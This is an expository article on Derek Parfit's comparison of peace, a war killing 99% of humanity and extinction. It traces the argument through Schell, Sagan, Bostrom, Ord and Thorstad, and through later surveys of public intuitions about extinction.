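# Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and human extinction

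## Parfit's three outcomes and the argument from the lost future

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he disagreed. He thought the difference between that war and extinction is "very much greater", because extinction eliminates the remaining 1% and everyone who could have lived after them. The comparison takes up about a page at the end of the book, but philosophers who write about human extinction still often begin with it, and psychologists have since put Parfit's question to the public.

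The *first difference* is how much worse a war that kills 99% of humanity is than peace, and the *second difference* is how much worse a war that kills 100% is than one that kills 99%. *Recovery* means that the survivors rebuild the population and civilisation, so that the long future remains possible. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and an *existential risk* is a risk of such a catastrophe. Later writers introduced the phrase "existential risk", which does not appear in Parfit's passage, but his third outcome, extinction, is the clearest example of the kind of catastrophe they had in mind.

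### The passage and the argument

Parfit makes the comparison in "How both Human History, and the History of Ethics, May Be Just Beginning", the last of the 154 sections of *Reasons and Persons*. Most of the book is about rationality, self-interest and personal identity. In the fourth part, which is about future generations, Parfit looks for a theory of how good or bad it is to bring more people into existence. He admits he has not found one.

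The closing section is more hopeful. Parfit rejects the view that ethics cannot progress because everything has already been said, arguing that hardly anyone has tried to do ethics without religion. Very few atheists made it their life's work before the recent past, and many people have studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. Parfit then turns rather abruptly to the nuclear comparison before returning to ethics as the field where progress could be greatest. The long future is therefore both what a nuclear war might destroy and a reason to think that moral philosophy might still progress.

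Parfit states the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion more years.
2. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old.
3. So, unless people destroy humanity, everything up to now may be a tiny part of civilised history.
4. After a war that kills 99%, the survivors can still bring about the rest of that history. After a war that kills everyone, nobody can.
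5. The rest of that history would be enormously valuable.
6. So the second difference is much greater than the first.

If only the deaths counted, the difference between peace and the 99% war would be 99 times the difference between that war and extinction. Parfit's view that the second difference is greater therefore depends on the future. He supplies the figures about the Earth and civilisation himself, and appeals to two groups of moral thinkers for the value of the future. He never says that the survivors of the 99% war would recover, but he writes as if they would, because only then could the difference between that war and extinction be nearly the whole of history.

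Parfit compares this possible history to a day and says that what has happened so far takes up only a fraction of a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if it represents a billion years, each second represents about 11,600 years. Ten thousand years of civilisation then take up about 0.9 seconds, and five thousand years about 0.4 seconds.

The argument is weaker on how long humanity will last. A planet can stay habitable for a billion years without its inhabitants surviving nearly that long, and Parfit claims only that history so far *may* be a tiny fraction of the whole, without giving a probability. The loss from extinction is the expected future, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability, and this could be much shorter than a billion years.

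### Schell and Sagan

Parfit was writing when fear of nuclear war was acute. McMahan (1982), in *The End of the Future*, thought that the Reagan administration's posturing had finally alerted Americans to the danger, and that a series of *New Yorker* articles by the journalist Jonathan Schell had given the campaign against the arms race much of its inspiration. The American and Soviet arsenals held close to 50,000 nuclear weapons. Estimates of the immediate deaths in a major exchange ranged from several hundred million to 1.1 billion, so on those estimates the direct effects alone would fall far short of killing 99% of humanity.

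Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, had already distinguished the two losses that Parfit compares. One is the death of everyone alive, and the other, which Schell calls "in a sense even huger", is the cancellation of all later generations. Schell separates them by imagining two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million people on a habitable Earth. In the second, a substance sterilises everybody but does no other harm, so the species dies out even though nobody's life is shortened. Apart from what it does to the last people's lives, the sterilisation can be bad only because of the future that is lost.

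Parfit may have drawn on Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*. The book is in his bibliography, though the index of names has no other entry for Schell. In the acknowledgements, Parfit says that he has a weak memory and has probably presented other people's ideas as his own, and he hopes that most of these forgotten sources are at least in the bibliography. This evidence is only suggestive. Elsewhere in the book, Schell treats the stake in extinction as infinite, so that even a small risk of it counts morally as a certainty. Parfit treats the future as finite, and his argument is about how bad the outcomes are, with no claim about how to act on small probabilities.

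The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, made much the same argument with numbers. He was answering people who saw only a factor of ten between several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years and a further ten million years for the species, roughly the usual span for a successful one. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes, and with about five billion people in each, some 500 trillion people still to come. By this count, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills 500 million. Sagan's time span is a hundredth of Parfit's, but both give the same ranking. Sagan's seems better founded, since it is based on how long species last instead of how long the planet does.

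Sagan wrote to publicise new findings that smoke and dust from burning cities could chill the whole planet. He and his colleagues announced them on 31 October and 1 November 1983. Parfit had dated his acknowledgements 12 September, the day before his text went to the printer, so his remark that we could now destroy mankind did not depend on that announcement.

### Why two opposed groups would agree

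Parfit had no finished moral theory from which to derive his ranking, so he names two groups who disagree about what is valuable and argues that both would accept the ranking.

The first group, classical utilitarians, hold that happiness is what makes lives go well. They also accept the *total view*, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of wellbeing in it, no matter who has it or when they live. On this view, extinction would mean losing the happiness of many billions of future lives. (This assumes that future lives would be happy on balance. If they were miserable, the same reasoning would count in favour of extinction.) Parfit himself did not accept the total view. It implies the Repugnant Conclusion, his name for the claim that a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of people with excellent lives, and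 he wanted a theory that avoids this.

Parfit writes that to utilitarians, wiping out humanity would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes", and adds that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick said the same. He gives no reference, and Sidgwick's claim was slightly different. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick writes that if everyone refused to have children, a utilitarian would have to call it "the greatest of conceivable crimes", without Parfit's "by far". He mentions this refusal in a discussion of celibacy, as an example of something that is harmless when a few people do it but would be disastrous if everyone did.

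Correcting the misquotation doesn't weaken Parfit's case. If anything, the original wording supports it better, because people who refuse to have children kill nobody. Nearly all of the loss in Sidgwick's example is therefore in the future, as it is in Schell's sterilisation example. Taken literally, Sidgwick's superlative even looks too strong for his example, because a war that killed everyone would eliminate the same future and also cut short every present life, so a utilitarian should think the war worse.

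Sidgwick says the verdict rests on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals, a condition that Parfit's version omits. The condition matters because Sidgwick also thought it arbitrary to leave the pleasure of any sentient being out of the sum. A utilitarian therefore has to ask what would happen to other animals in a world without people, which Parfit does not discuss.

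The other group thinks that the mere sum of happiness has little value. They value what Parfit, following Sidgwick, calls the *ideal goods*: science, art and moral progress, by which he means an advance towards a wholly just world community. They value these goods apart from the happiness they bring. For this group, extinction is so bad because it would prevent the highest achievements of all three kinds, which would come in future centuries.

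This second argument for the ranking requires a much shorter future than a billion years. The best work in mathematics or moral philosophy might come within a few more centuries. But the argument does depend on the best being still to come, and Parfit defends that claim too briefly. He says that there could clearly be higher achievements in all the arts and sciences. He supports this for ethics by pointing out that the subject is so young, but he gives no argument for the arts, and plenty of people would doubt that poetry, for example, has been getting better.

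In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, which Parfit's bibliography lists as forthcoming, McMahan gives a reason to doubt that utilitarians can fully explain why extinction would be bad. Suppose humanity could double the number of future people by settling a second planet. Staying on Earth would then prevent as many future lives as extinction would if there were no second planet to settle, yet hardly anyone would think the two equally bad. McMahan's explanation is that extinction, unlike staying on one planet, also ends the development of human culture and takes away much of the meaning of existing people's lives. A believer in ideal goods can therefore explain part of the badness of extinction that a count of lives misses.

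### The arithmetic, and what it assumes about recovery

Parfit does no calculation beyond the comparison with a day, so the following reconstruction is not his. It is also cruder than either group's view, because it counts every life equally, present or future, and ignores differences in how well the lives go. Anyone who thinks that people who are never born lose nothing will reject it, but it shows how much the ranking depends on each assumption.

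Let N be the present population, F the number of future lives to expect after peace, and s the share of F still to expect after a war that kills 99%. Peace then contains N + F lives, the 99% war leaves 0.01N + sF, and extinction leaves none. Subtracting gives the two differences:

First difference = 0.99N + (1 − s)F

Second difference = 0.01N + sF

The second difference is greater only if (2s − 1)F is more than 0.98N.

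If N is 8 billion, roughly the present population, and recovery is certain and complete (s = 1), the second difference is greater once F passes 7.84 billion. With a steady population of 8 billion and lives of a century each, as in Sagan's calculation, that takes only about 98 years. One can therefore agree with Parfit about which difference is greater without believing that humanity has a billion years ahead of it, or accepting the far larger numbers that Nick Bostrom later worked with.

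Humanity would have to survive longer for the second difference to be "very much greater" than the first. With s still at 1, the second difference is 100 times the first if there are about 790 billion future lives, which would take some 9,900 years on the same assumptions. The ratio would reach about 100,000 to 1 after ten million years and about ten million to 1 after a billion years.

These huge ratios disappear once recovery is less than certain. When F is vast, the present population hardly affects either difference, so the ratio of the second to the first is close to s/(1 − s), which does not depend on how long the future lasts.

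| Share of the future left after the 99% war (s) | Future lives (F) above which the second difference is greater | Ratio of second difference to first when F is vast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.84 billion | grows without limit as F grows |
| 0.9 | 9.8 billion | 9 to 1 |
| 0.75 | about 15.7 billion | 3 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 39.2 billion | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | none | just under 1 to 1 |
| 0.4 | none | about 0.67 to 1 |

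So a one in ten chance that the survivors never recover reduces the ratio from ten million to 1 down to 9 to 1. At one chance in two, Parfit's ranking fails however long the future is, because a war that kills 99% and probably also ends civilisation for good has already destroyed most of what extinction would destroy. Someone could care about future generations as much as Parfit did, be pessimistic about the survivors' chances of recovery, and consistently say that the first difference is greater.

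Parfit's ordering requires only a modest future, and his "very much greater" requires a long one, but both require that recovery be likely. A delay would not matter much. Taking 10,000 years to rebuild would use up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future, so s would be close to the probability that the survivors rebuild at all. One per cent of 8 billion is 80 million people, which sounds like enough to repopulate the planet. It is harder to say whether they could regain anything like science and a just world community on an Earth that the war had poisoned and perhaps chilled. Someone who believes in ideal goods needs that recovery as well as the numbers, because a million years of subsistence farming would add a great many lives to F but might add very little to mathematics.

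Parfit's contemporaries said more about this than he did. Schell says only that his few million survivors would *perhaps* one day restore the population to its former size. McMahan reports that most scientists thought extinction unlikely even in a nuclear war, but he takes it as uncontroversial that a large one would greatly reduce both the number of future people and the quality of their lives. He does not say for how long. If the reduction lasted a few centuries, s would stay near 1 and Parfit's ranking would hold. If it were permanent, the 99% war could itself be an existential catastrophe, and the second difference might be the smaller one.

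## What people answer when asked Parfit's question

Parfit was guessing when he wrote that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction, and nobody seems to have checked for 35 years. Schubert, Caviola and Faber then surveyed about 2,500 people, drawn from the British and American public and students at Oxford, and asked most of them a version of his question. They published the results in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019).

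Parfit correctly guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and extinction. Without further prompting, only 23% of the British sample and 19% of the American sample thought the second difference was greater. But fairly small changes to the question changed these figures considerably, so the answers depend a lot on what people had in mind.

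### The wording and the ranking stage

In the basic version, the three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Schubert and colleagues dropped "peace" because its pleasant associations might have affected the answers. They left out nuclear war because they saw no reason to name a cause, and they lowered 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible.

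Lowering the death toll also reduces the first difference, counted in deaths alone, from 99 times the second to only four times. This should make it easier to agree with Parfit, as should removing the attractions of "peace", so the majority against him would probably have been larger with his own wording.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Only those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then answered which difference is greater, in terms of badness. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

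The ranking stage removed 17% of the British group that saw the basic version, 12% of the American group and 34% of the Oxford students. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk about the experiments, Schubert (2018) advised against reading much into the unexpected rankings, since online surveys always get some baffling answers. That explanation is less convincing for the Oxford students, given how many were excluded. Some of them may have sincerely thought extinction better than the survival of a fifth of humanity, which would put them even further from Parfit than the majority. The exclusions can't explain the result among the public, though. Even if everyone excluded from the British group had sided with Parfit, only 37% of the group would have agreed with him.

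### Five versions of the question

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people compare the outcomes by their immediate harm because they feel so strongly for the victims, and that people also neglect the long-term consequences. To test these ideas, they wrote four more versions of the question and gave each participant one of the five at random.

Two of the new versions are meant to reduce the influence of sympathy for individual victims. In one, the catastrophe kills zebras instead of people. The researchers assumed that participants would feel less for individual zebras but might still care about the species, and they chose zebras because their extinction, unlike that of pigs or dogs, would probably affect humans very little. In the other, the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people sterile, much as in Schell's example.

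The other two versions concern the future. One keeps the basic outcomes and adds a reminder to consider their long-term consequences. Participants read that humanity could have a long future if it avoids extinction, even after a catastrophe that kills many people, because it could recover. They could have worked this out for themselves. The utopian version adds the new information that humanity goes on to live for a very long time without war, crime, depression or sadness. After the 80% catastrophe, it first recovers to its original size, whereas extinction destroys all human knowledge and culture.

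The table shows the percentage of people who found extinction uniquely bad among those who passed the ranking stage. The last column is for people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (control) | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% (24 of 28) |
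| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% (not significantly above control) | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% (35 of 37) |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term, but do care how good the future would be.

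### Is it neglect?

Neglect of the future is probably part of the explanation. The reminder doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries. In Britain the share still doubles, from 19% to 39%, if we count everyone who saw each version, including those who failed the ranking stage. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still chose the first difference after reading the reminder. Among those who read about the utopian future, 23% of the British and 33% of the Americans chose it too, and they can hardly have overlooked the future. Some of them may hold that people who never exist lose nothing, a view that several moral philosophers defend.

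The reminder may also have steered people. Asking participants to "please remember" the long term strongly hints at what the researchers think matters, and some participants will answer accordingly. A matching reminder about the victims would have helped to measure this effect. When someone at the talk suggested a version that emphasised suffering, Schubert said the team had not considered one.

The evidence that sympathy for the victims drives the answers is weaker. Sterilisation raised the American share by only ten percentage points, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). If people were mainly thinking about the deaths, removing them should have changed more answers. But participants may have seen infertility as a serious harm in itself, in which case the first difference still involves four times as many victims as the second. In the zebra version, people may feel less for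 the victims, but they may also apply different values, because they are used to thinking of wild animals as species to conserve.

The utopian version had the largest effect, but that effect is also the hardest to interpret. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, skimmed the study and decided not to prioritise it. Its main worry about this version was that it seemed "a bit like leading the witness". Schubert had already warned that the utopian text was a very strong manipulation and that a weaker one might have persuaded fewer people.

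Another problem is that the utopian text changes both the quality of the future and the certainty of recovery. Schubert and colleagues credit the rise from 50% to 77% in Britain to the quality of the future. But participants who saw the reminder read only that recovery was possible, while those who saw the utopian version read that it would happen. Parfit's ranking depends on recovery being likely, so certainty about recovery could account for much of the rise. A version with certain recovery and a long future about as good as the present would have been useful. The utilitarian half of Parfit's argument needs no better future than that, provided that present lives are happy on balance.

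In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that participants who expected a better future also judged extinction worse (a correlation of 0.51). The average participant expected the future to be roughly as good as the present. According to the preprint *End of world beliefs are common*, one-third of Americans believe that the world will end within their lifetime. Someone who believes this could share all of Parfit's values and still judge the first difference greater, because they would expect extinction to cut off very little future.

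Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version of the question, without prompting, compared with 23% and 19% of the public. Schubert and colleagues recruited this small, self-selected sample of 28 people through social media groups and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The 95% confidence interval for the 86% is roughly 69% to 94%, which is still far above the public's figures. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for working to prevent it. Joining these groups may also lead people to that view, because they hear Parfit's argument there, and some of the 28 had probably met the question before.

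### How high a priority people give to extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. They ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China between July 2022 and March 2024. In the three samples asked whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither, 66% to 70% said bad.

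The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, found the same median for the next 100 years, so the figure seems fairly solid. But the median American thought the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to be the very highest priority. The Chinese medians were 15% for the chance of extinction and 40% for the chance that would make prevention the highest priority, neither significantly different from the American figures.

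Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly change how participants weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current problems. In another experiment, participants took 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. Their priorities and thresholds hardly differed from those of untrained participants, though the training lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

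The 30% threshold is surprisingly high even for someone who cares only about people alive today, so it may not be further evidence that people neglect future generations. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. So people either don't combine probabilities and stakes in this way, or they doubt that society could do much about the risk. In one American sample, 92% thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly, but many of them may still doubt that it could do much.

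Answers about priorities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of three outcomes, and no independent team seems to have replicated it. The findings about Parfit's own question therefore come from one group of researchers, though that group did repeat its British experiment in the United States. More evidence on related questions may come from Oregon Research Institute's *The End of the World*, a project studying how the public responds to human extinction and to lesser global catastrophes.

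### What the answers count for

The surveys confirm Parfit's prediction about other people, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those people are right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Schubert concludes that the public's views on extinction "may be relatively unstable", partly because most people have not thought much about the subject. Some experimental philosophers use this sort of instability to criticise the whole practice of appealing to intuitions, citing evidence such as intuitions that vary with the order of the questions or with incidental emotions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Experimental Philosophy*). If this criticism is fair, neither Parfit's opponents nor his supporters can get much support from the survey majorities, which favour his opponents in the basic version and his supporters in the utopian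 one.

Schubert and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well they resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Parfit's supporters might take this to mean that careful thinkers tend to agree with him. But the link was weak in the American sample, with an odds ratio of 1.2 (1 means no link), and it doesn't show that reflection changed anyone's mind.

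Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested the effect of reflection more directly by telling some participants to rely on their intuition and others to deliberate. Deliberation moved people slightly towards preferring the population with the greater total happiness, as the total view recommends. But participants still tended to think, as hardly any philosopher would, that a world of 1,000 people in extreme misery would be better with another 1,000 people in slightly less extreme misery, apparently because the additions raise the average. According to Reinstein's summary of two expert reviews of the paper, one reviewer doubts that such answers express moral intuitions at all, since nobody has experience of choosing between populations.

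Surveys may be more useful for testing Parfit's premises about the value of future happiness and of the ideal goods, to which the public seems more sympathetic. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons people rated strongest included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Caviola and colleagues found that people think it good to add a happy person to an empty world. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a small humanity that lasts long, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to one that ends sooner.

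*Longtermism summary*, DM's report on a small pilot survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, found that people on average supported an argument for putting those in need today first, and were neutral about an argument for giving priority to the far future. This is some evidence against Parfit's view, but it doesn't quite contradict him, because both arguments were about whom to help and his question is about which outcome is worse. Someone could think we should help people who are suffering now first and still agree with him that the second difference is greater.

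## How Bostrom and Ord used the comparison

Parfit ranked three outcomes but didn't say what anyone should do about them. The Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), later used his comparison to argue that preventing existential catastrophes should be among humanity's top priorities. Parfit's ranking alone doesn't establish their conclusion, because the effort a danger deserves also depends on how likely it is and how much people can do about it.

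### Bostrom's numbers

Bostrom quotes Parfit's passage in full. Before it, he presents a graph of world population over the past century, on which the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust are barely visible. An existential catastrophe could show up clearly on such a graph, but he thinks it would be bad mainly because it would destroy the future. He then estimates how large that future could be.

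For his most cautious estimate, Bostrom takes Parfit's figure of a billion habitable years and assumes that the Earth can sustain a billion people at a time, about an eighth of the present population. That gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10^-8, so it is worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 (a hundred million) lives in expectation.

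Bostrom estimates that the future could contain at least 10^34 years of human life if people settle space. If most future minds run on computers, his estimate rises to at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this last figure only a 1% chance of being correct and still concludes that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. His figures actually give 10^30 lives. This error of a factor of ten billion doesn't change his conclusion, so the exact size of the future hardly matters when the numbers are this large.

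More importantly, Bostrom says that the Earth has the *potential* for 10^16 lives and then treats 10^16 as a minimum for the *expected* loss, although humanity may not last long enough for that many people to live. He could reply that even a tiny chance of 10^52 lives would bring the expected number above 10^16. But his cautious estimate would then depend on the possibility of software minds, which it was meant to leave out.

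Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. These assumptions are close to the total view. He calls this a simplified case and mentions other reasons to prevent existential catastrophe, including the philosopher Robert Adams's idea that humanity's future is a shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Adams includes science, art and the search for a more just society in this project, so his view is close to Parfit's appeal to the ideal goods.

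Bostrom derives from this a rule he calls *maxipok*, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so anyone following maximin would act as if extinction were coming.

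Maxipok can favour the worse option even for someone who cares only about the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future from 99% of its full value to 95%. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Parfit's example meets this condition if the survivors recover, but many real choices do not.

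### From extinction to lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers more than extinction. It includes "unrecovered collapse", in which humanity loses much of its technology and economy and never regains them.

Parfit draws the main line between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Bostrom draws it between catastrophes from which humanity recovers and those from which it doesn't, so he counts a 99% war whose survivors never rebuild as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction.

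Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild eventually, even after a complete collapse, and says that anyone who disagrees needs to explain why they wouldn't. He isn't worried about how long this would take, and calls even several million years "brief" in this context.

More strangely, Bostrom's definition also counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could achieve. A billion peaceful years on Earth at roughly today's level of technology would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even though they could contain all 10^16 lives in his cautious estimate. Parfit's argument doesn't require this conclusion. His utilitarians would consider those billion years an enormous good, provided that the lives were happy.

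### Ord's two wars

Ord, who calls Parfit his mentor, retells the comparison in the second chapter of *The Precipice*. He leaves out peace and compares only the two wars, so he never asks which of the two differences is greater. He also stipulates that the survivors of the 99% war rebuild civilisation to its former heights after a dark age lasting centuries. Ord presents this as the war Parfit asked us to imagine, but Parfit's passage includes neither the dark age nor the rebuilding.

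This makes the contrast very clear, since both wars devastate the present but only one destroys the future. It also assumes that the survivors would rebuild, which is what Parfit's ranking most depends on. Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020), an article based on an interview with Ord, says only that the survivors "might" be able to rebuild some sort of civilisation.

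Ord argues separately that recovery is likely. Civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times, and survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops and animals, scrap metal in the ruins, and tools and knowledge scattered around the world. He also points out that the Black Death killed up to half of Europe's people without ending civilisation there. But the Black Death is weak evidence about a war that kills 99% of humanity, and all seven civilisations began on a planet that no war had damaged. Ord also warns that a collapse would leave humanity more vulnerable to the next disaster, which is another reason not to treat recovery as certain.

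The loss of the future is Ord's main reason for working on existential risk. He gives several other reasons so that people with different moral views can agree that the work is important, but not all of these reasons support Parfit's ranking.

The harm to people alive today mainly supports a large *first* difference, because the 99% war already causes 99% of the deaths. Ord's appeal to the past better supports Parfit's view. Survivors could resume projects that earlier generations began and no single generation could finish, such as ending war and understanding the world, and they could make amends for humanity's past wrongs. Ord also mentions the loss of temples, languages and poems, but the 99% war would destroy many of those too. And what we owe to the dead doesn't obviously grow with the number of centuries ahead, so it could make the second difference large, but hardly a million times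 the first.

Ord also compares humanity to a reckless adolescent who lacks what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence and patience. It would be reckless to risk either a war that kills 99% of humanity or one that kills everyone, so this criticism of humanity's behaviour does little to show that the second would be much worse than the first.

Ord's last reason, humanity's cosmic significance, supports Parfit's ranking better. If humans are the only beings in the universe who can tell right from wrong, extinction would end moral action everywhere, while the survivors of a 99% war could continue it. The difference between the war and extinction would then be large even if the future contained relatively few people, but this depends on our being alone, which Ord treats as an open question. He is most confident in the reasons based on the present and the future, but the first counts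 against Parfit's ranking and the second supports it.

### From outcomes to priorities

Even if the second difference is much greater, preventing extinction is not necessarily more urgent than preventing wars that humanity would survive, because those wars may be far more likely or easier to prevent. Bostrom's hundred million lives are the benefit of a tiny reduction in risk, and his calculation leaves out the resources needed to achieve it.

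Ord argues that the world badly neglects existential risk. The body responsible for the international ban on biological weapons has a budget of $1.4 million a year, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. He attributes the neglect partly to governments' incentives. A country with 1% of the world's people would pay the full cost of its own efforts to reduce the risk but get only about 1% of the benefit. The neglect makes it plausible that cheap ways to reduce the risk remain, but doesn't show how much they would achieve.

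The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more fundamental problem in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who want to prioritize existential risk also think the risk is very high, but Thorstad argues that a high risk can make reducing it *less* valuable, even on the total view.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if it is 20%.

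Suppose we cut this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity survives, this century and everything after it are worth v/r, where v is the value of one century. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. When the risk is high, cutting it by a given fraction prevents more extinctions, but each one prevented saves a shorter future. Halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, and eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life.

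Reducing the risk is worth more if civilisation grows. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, the gain becomes fv/r, which at 20% risk can't exceed five times the value of the present century. Thorstad also considers value growing with the cube of time, which could happen if humanity expanded through space in every direction. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times the present century, a large gain but far below Bostrom's figures.

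If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting a billion years. With ten billion lives a century, the expected future would be 40 billion lives, not Bostrom's 10^16. That expectation rises to 50 billion if humanity survives this century, so reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point adds 10^-8 × 50 billion = 500 expected lives, compared with Bostrom's hundred million.

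Parfit's ranking still holds. With 8 billion people alive today and certain recovery, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 7.92 billion lives, and the difference between that war and extinction is about 40 billion, about five times as great. But compared with peace, extinction is then only about six times as bad as the 99% war. If the war is more than about six times as likely as extinction, it carries the greater expected loss.

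Differences in probability of this size are realistic. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war and 0.1% for an existential catastrophe caused by one. If the other 4.9% consists of wars that kill 5 billion people and are followed by recovery, and we expect 40 billion future lives, the expected loss is 245 million lives from these wars and 48 million from existential catastrophe. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the expected loss from existential catastrophe is about 40,000 times the loss from the survivable wars. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so which risk takes priority depends on how long we expect the future to be.

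Ord can't avoid this problem by rejecting the economists' practice of discounting future benefits. He argues convincingly that people's happiness doesn't matter less because they live later. But Thorstad discounts the future only for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it.

### Will the danger pass?

The natural reply is that the risk won't stay at 20%. Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" when they become able to destroy themselves, and that those that survive it become much safer. Ord has a similar view of our time, which he calls the Precipice. Thorstad agrees that such a fall in risk could make reducing the present risk enormously valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

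The table shows the value in his model of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, in multiples of the value of one century.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

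The bottom row's later risk of 0.01% is about Ord's estimate for natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so that row roughly describes a world that has eliminated human-made dangers. If the world reaches that point in two centuries, the expected future is about 6,400 centuries, or 64 trillion lives. If recovery from the war is certain, the second difference is about 8,000 times the first.

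Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. People who think it is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they don't explain in enough detail how this would happen. He argues that even if all countries acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk as it would alone. But the risk would have to become 2,000 times smaller to fall from 20% to 0.01%.

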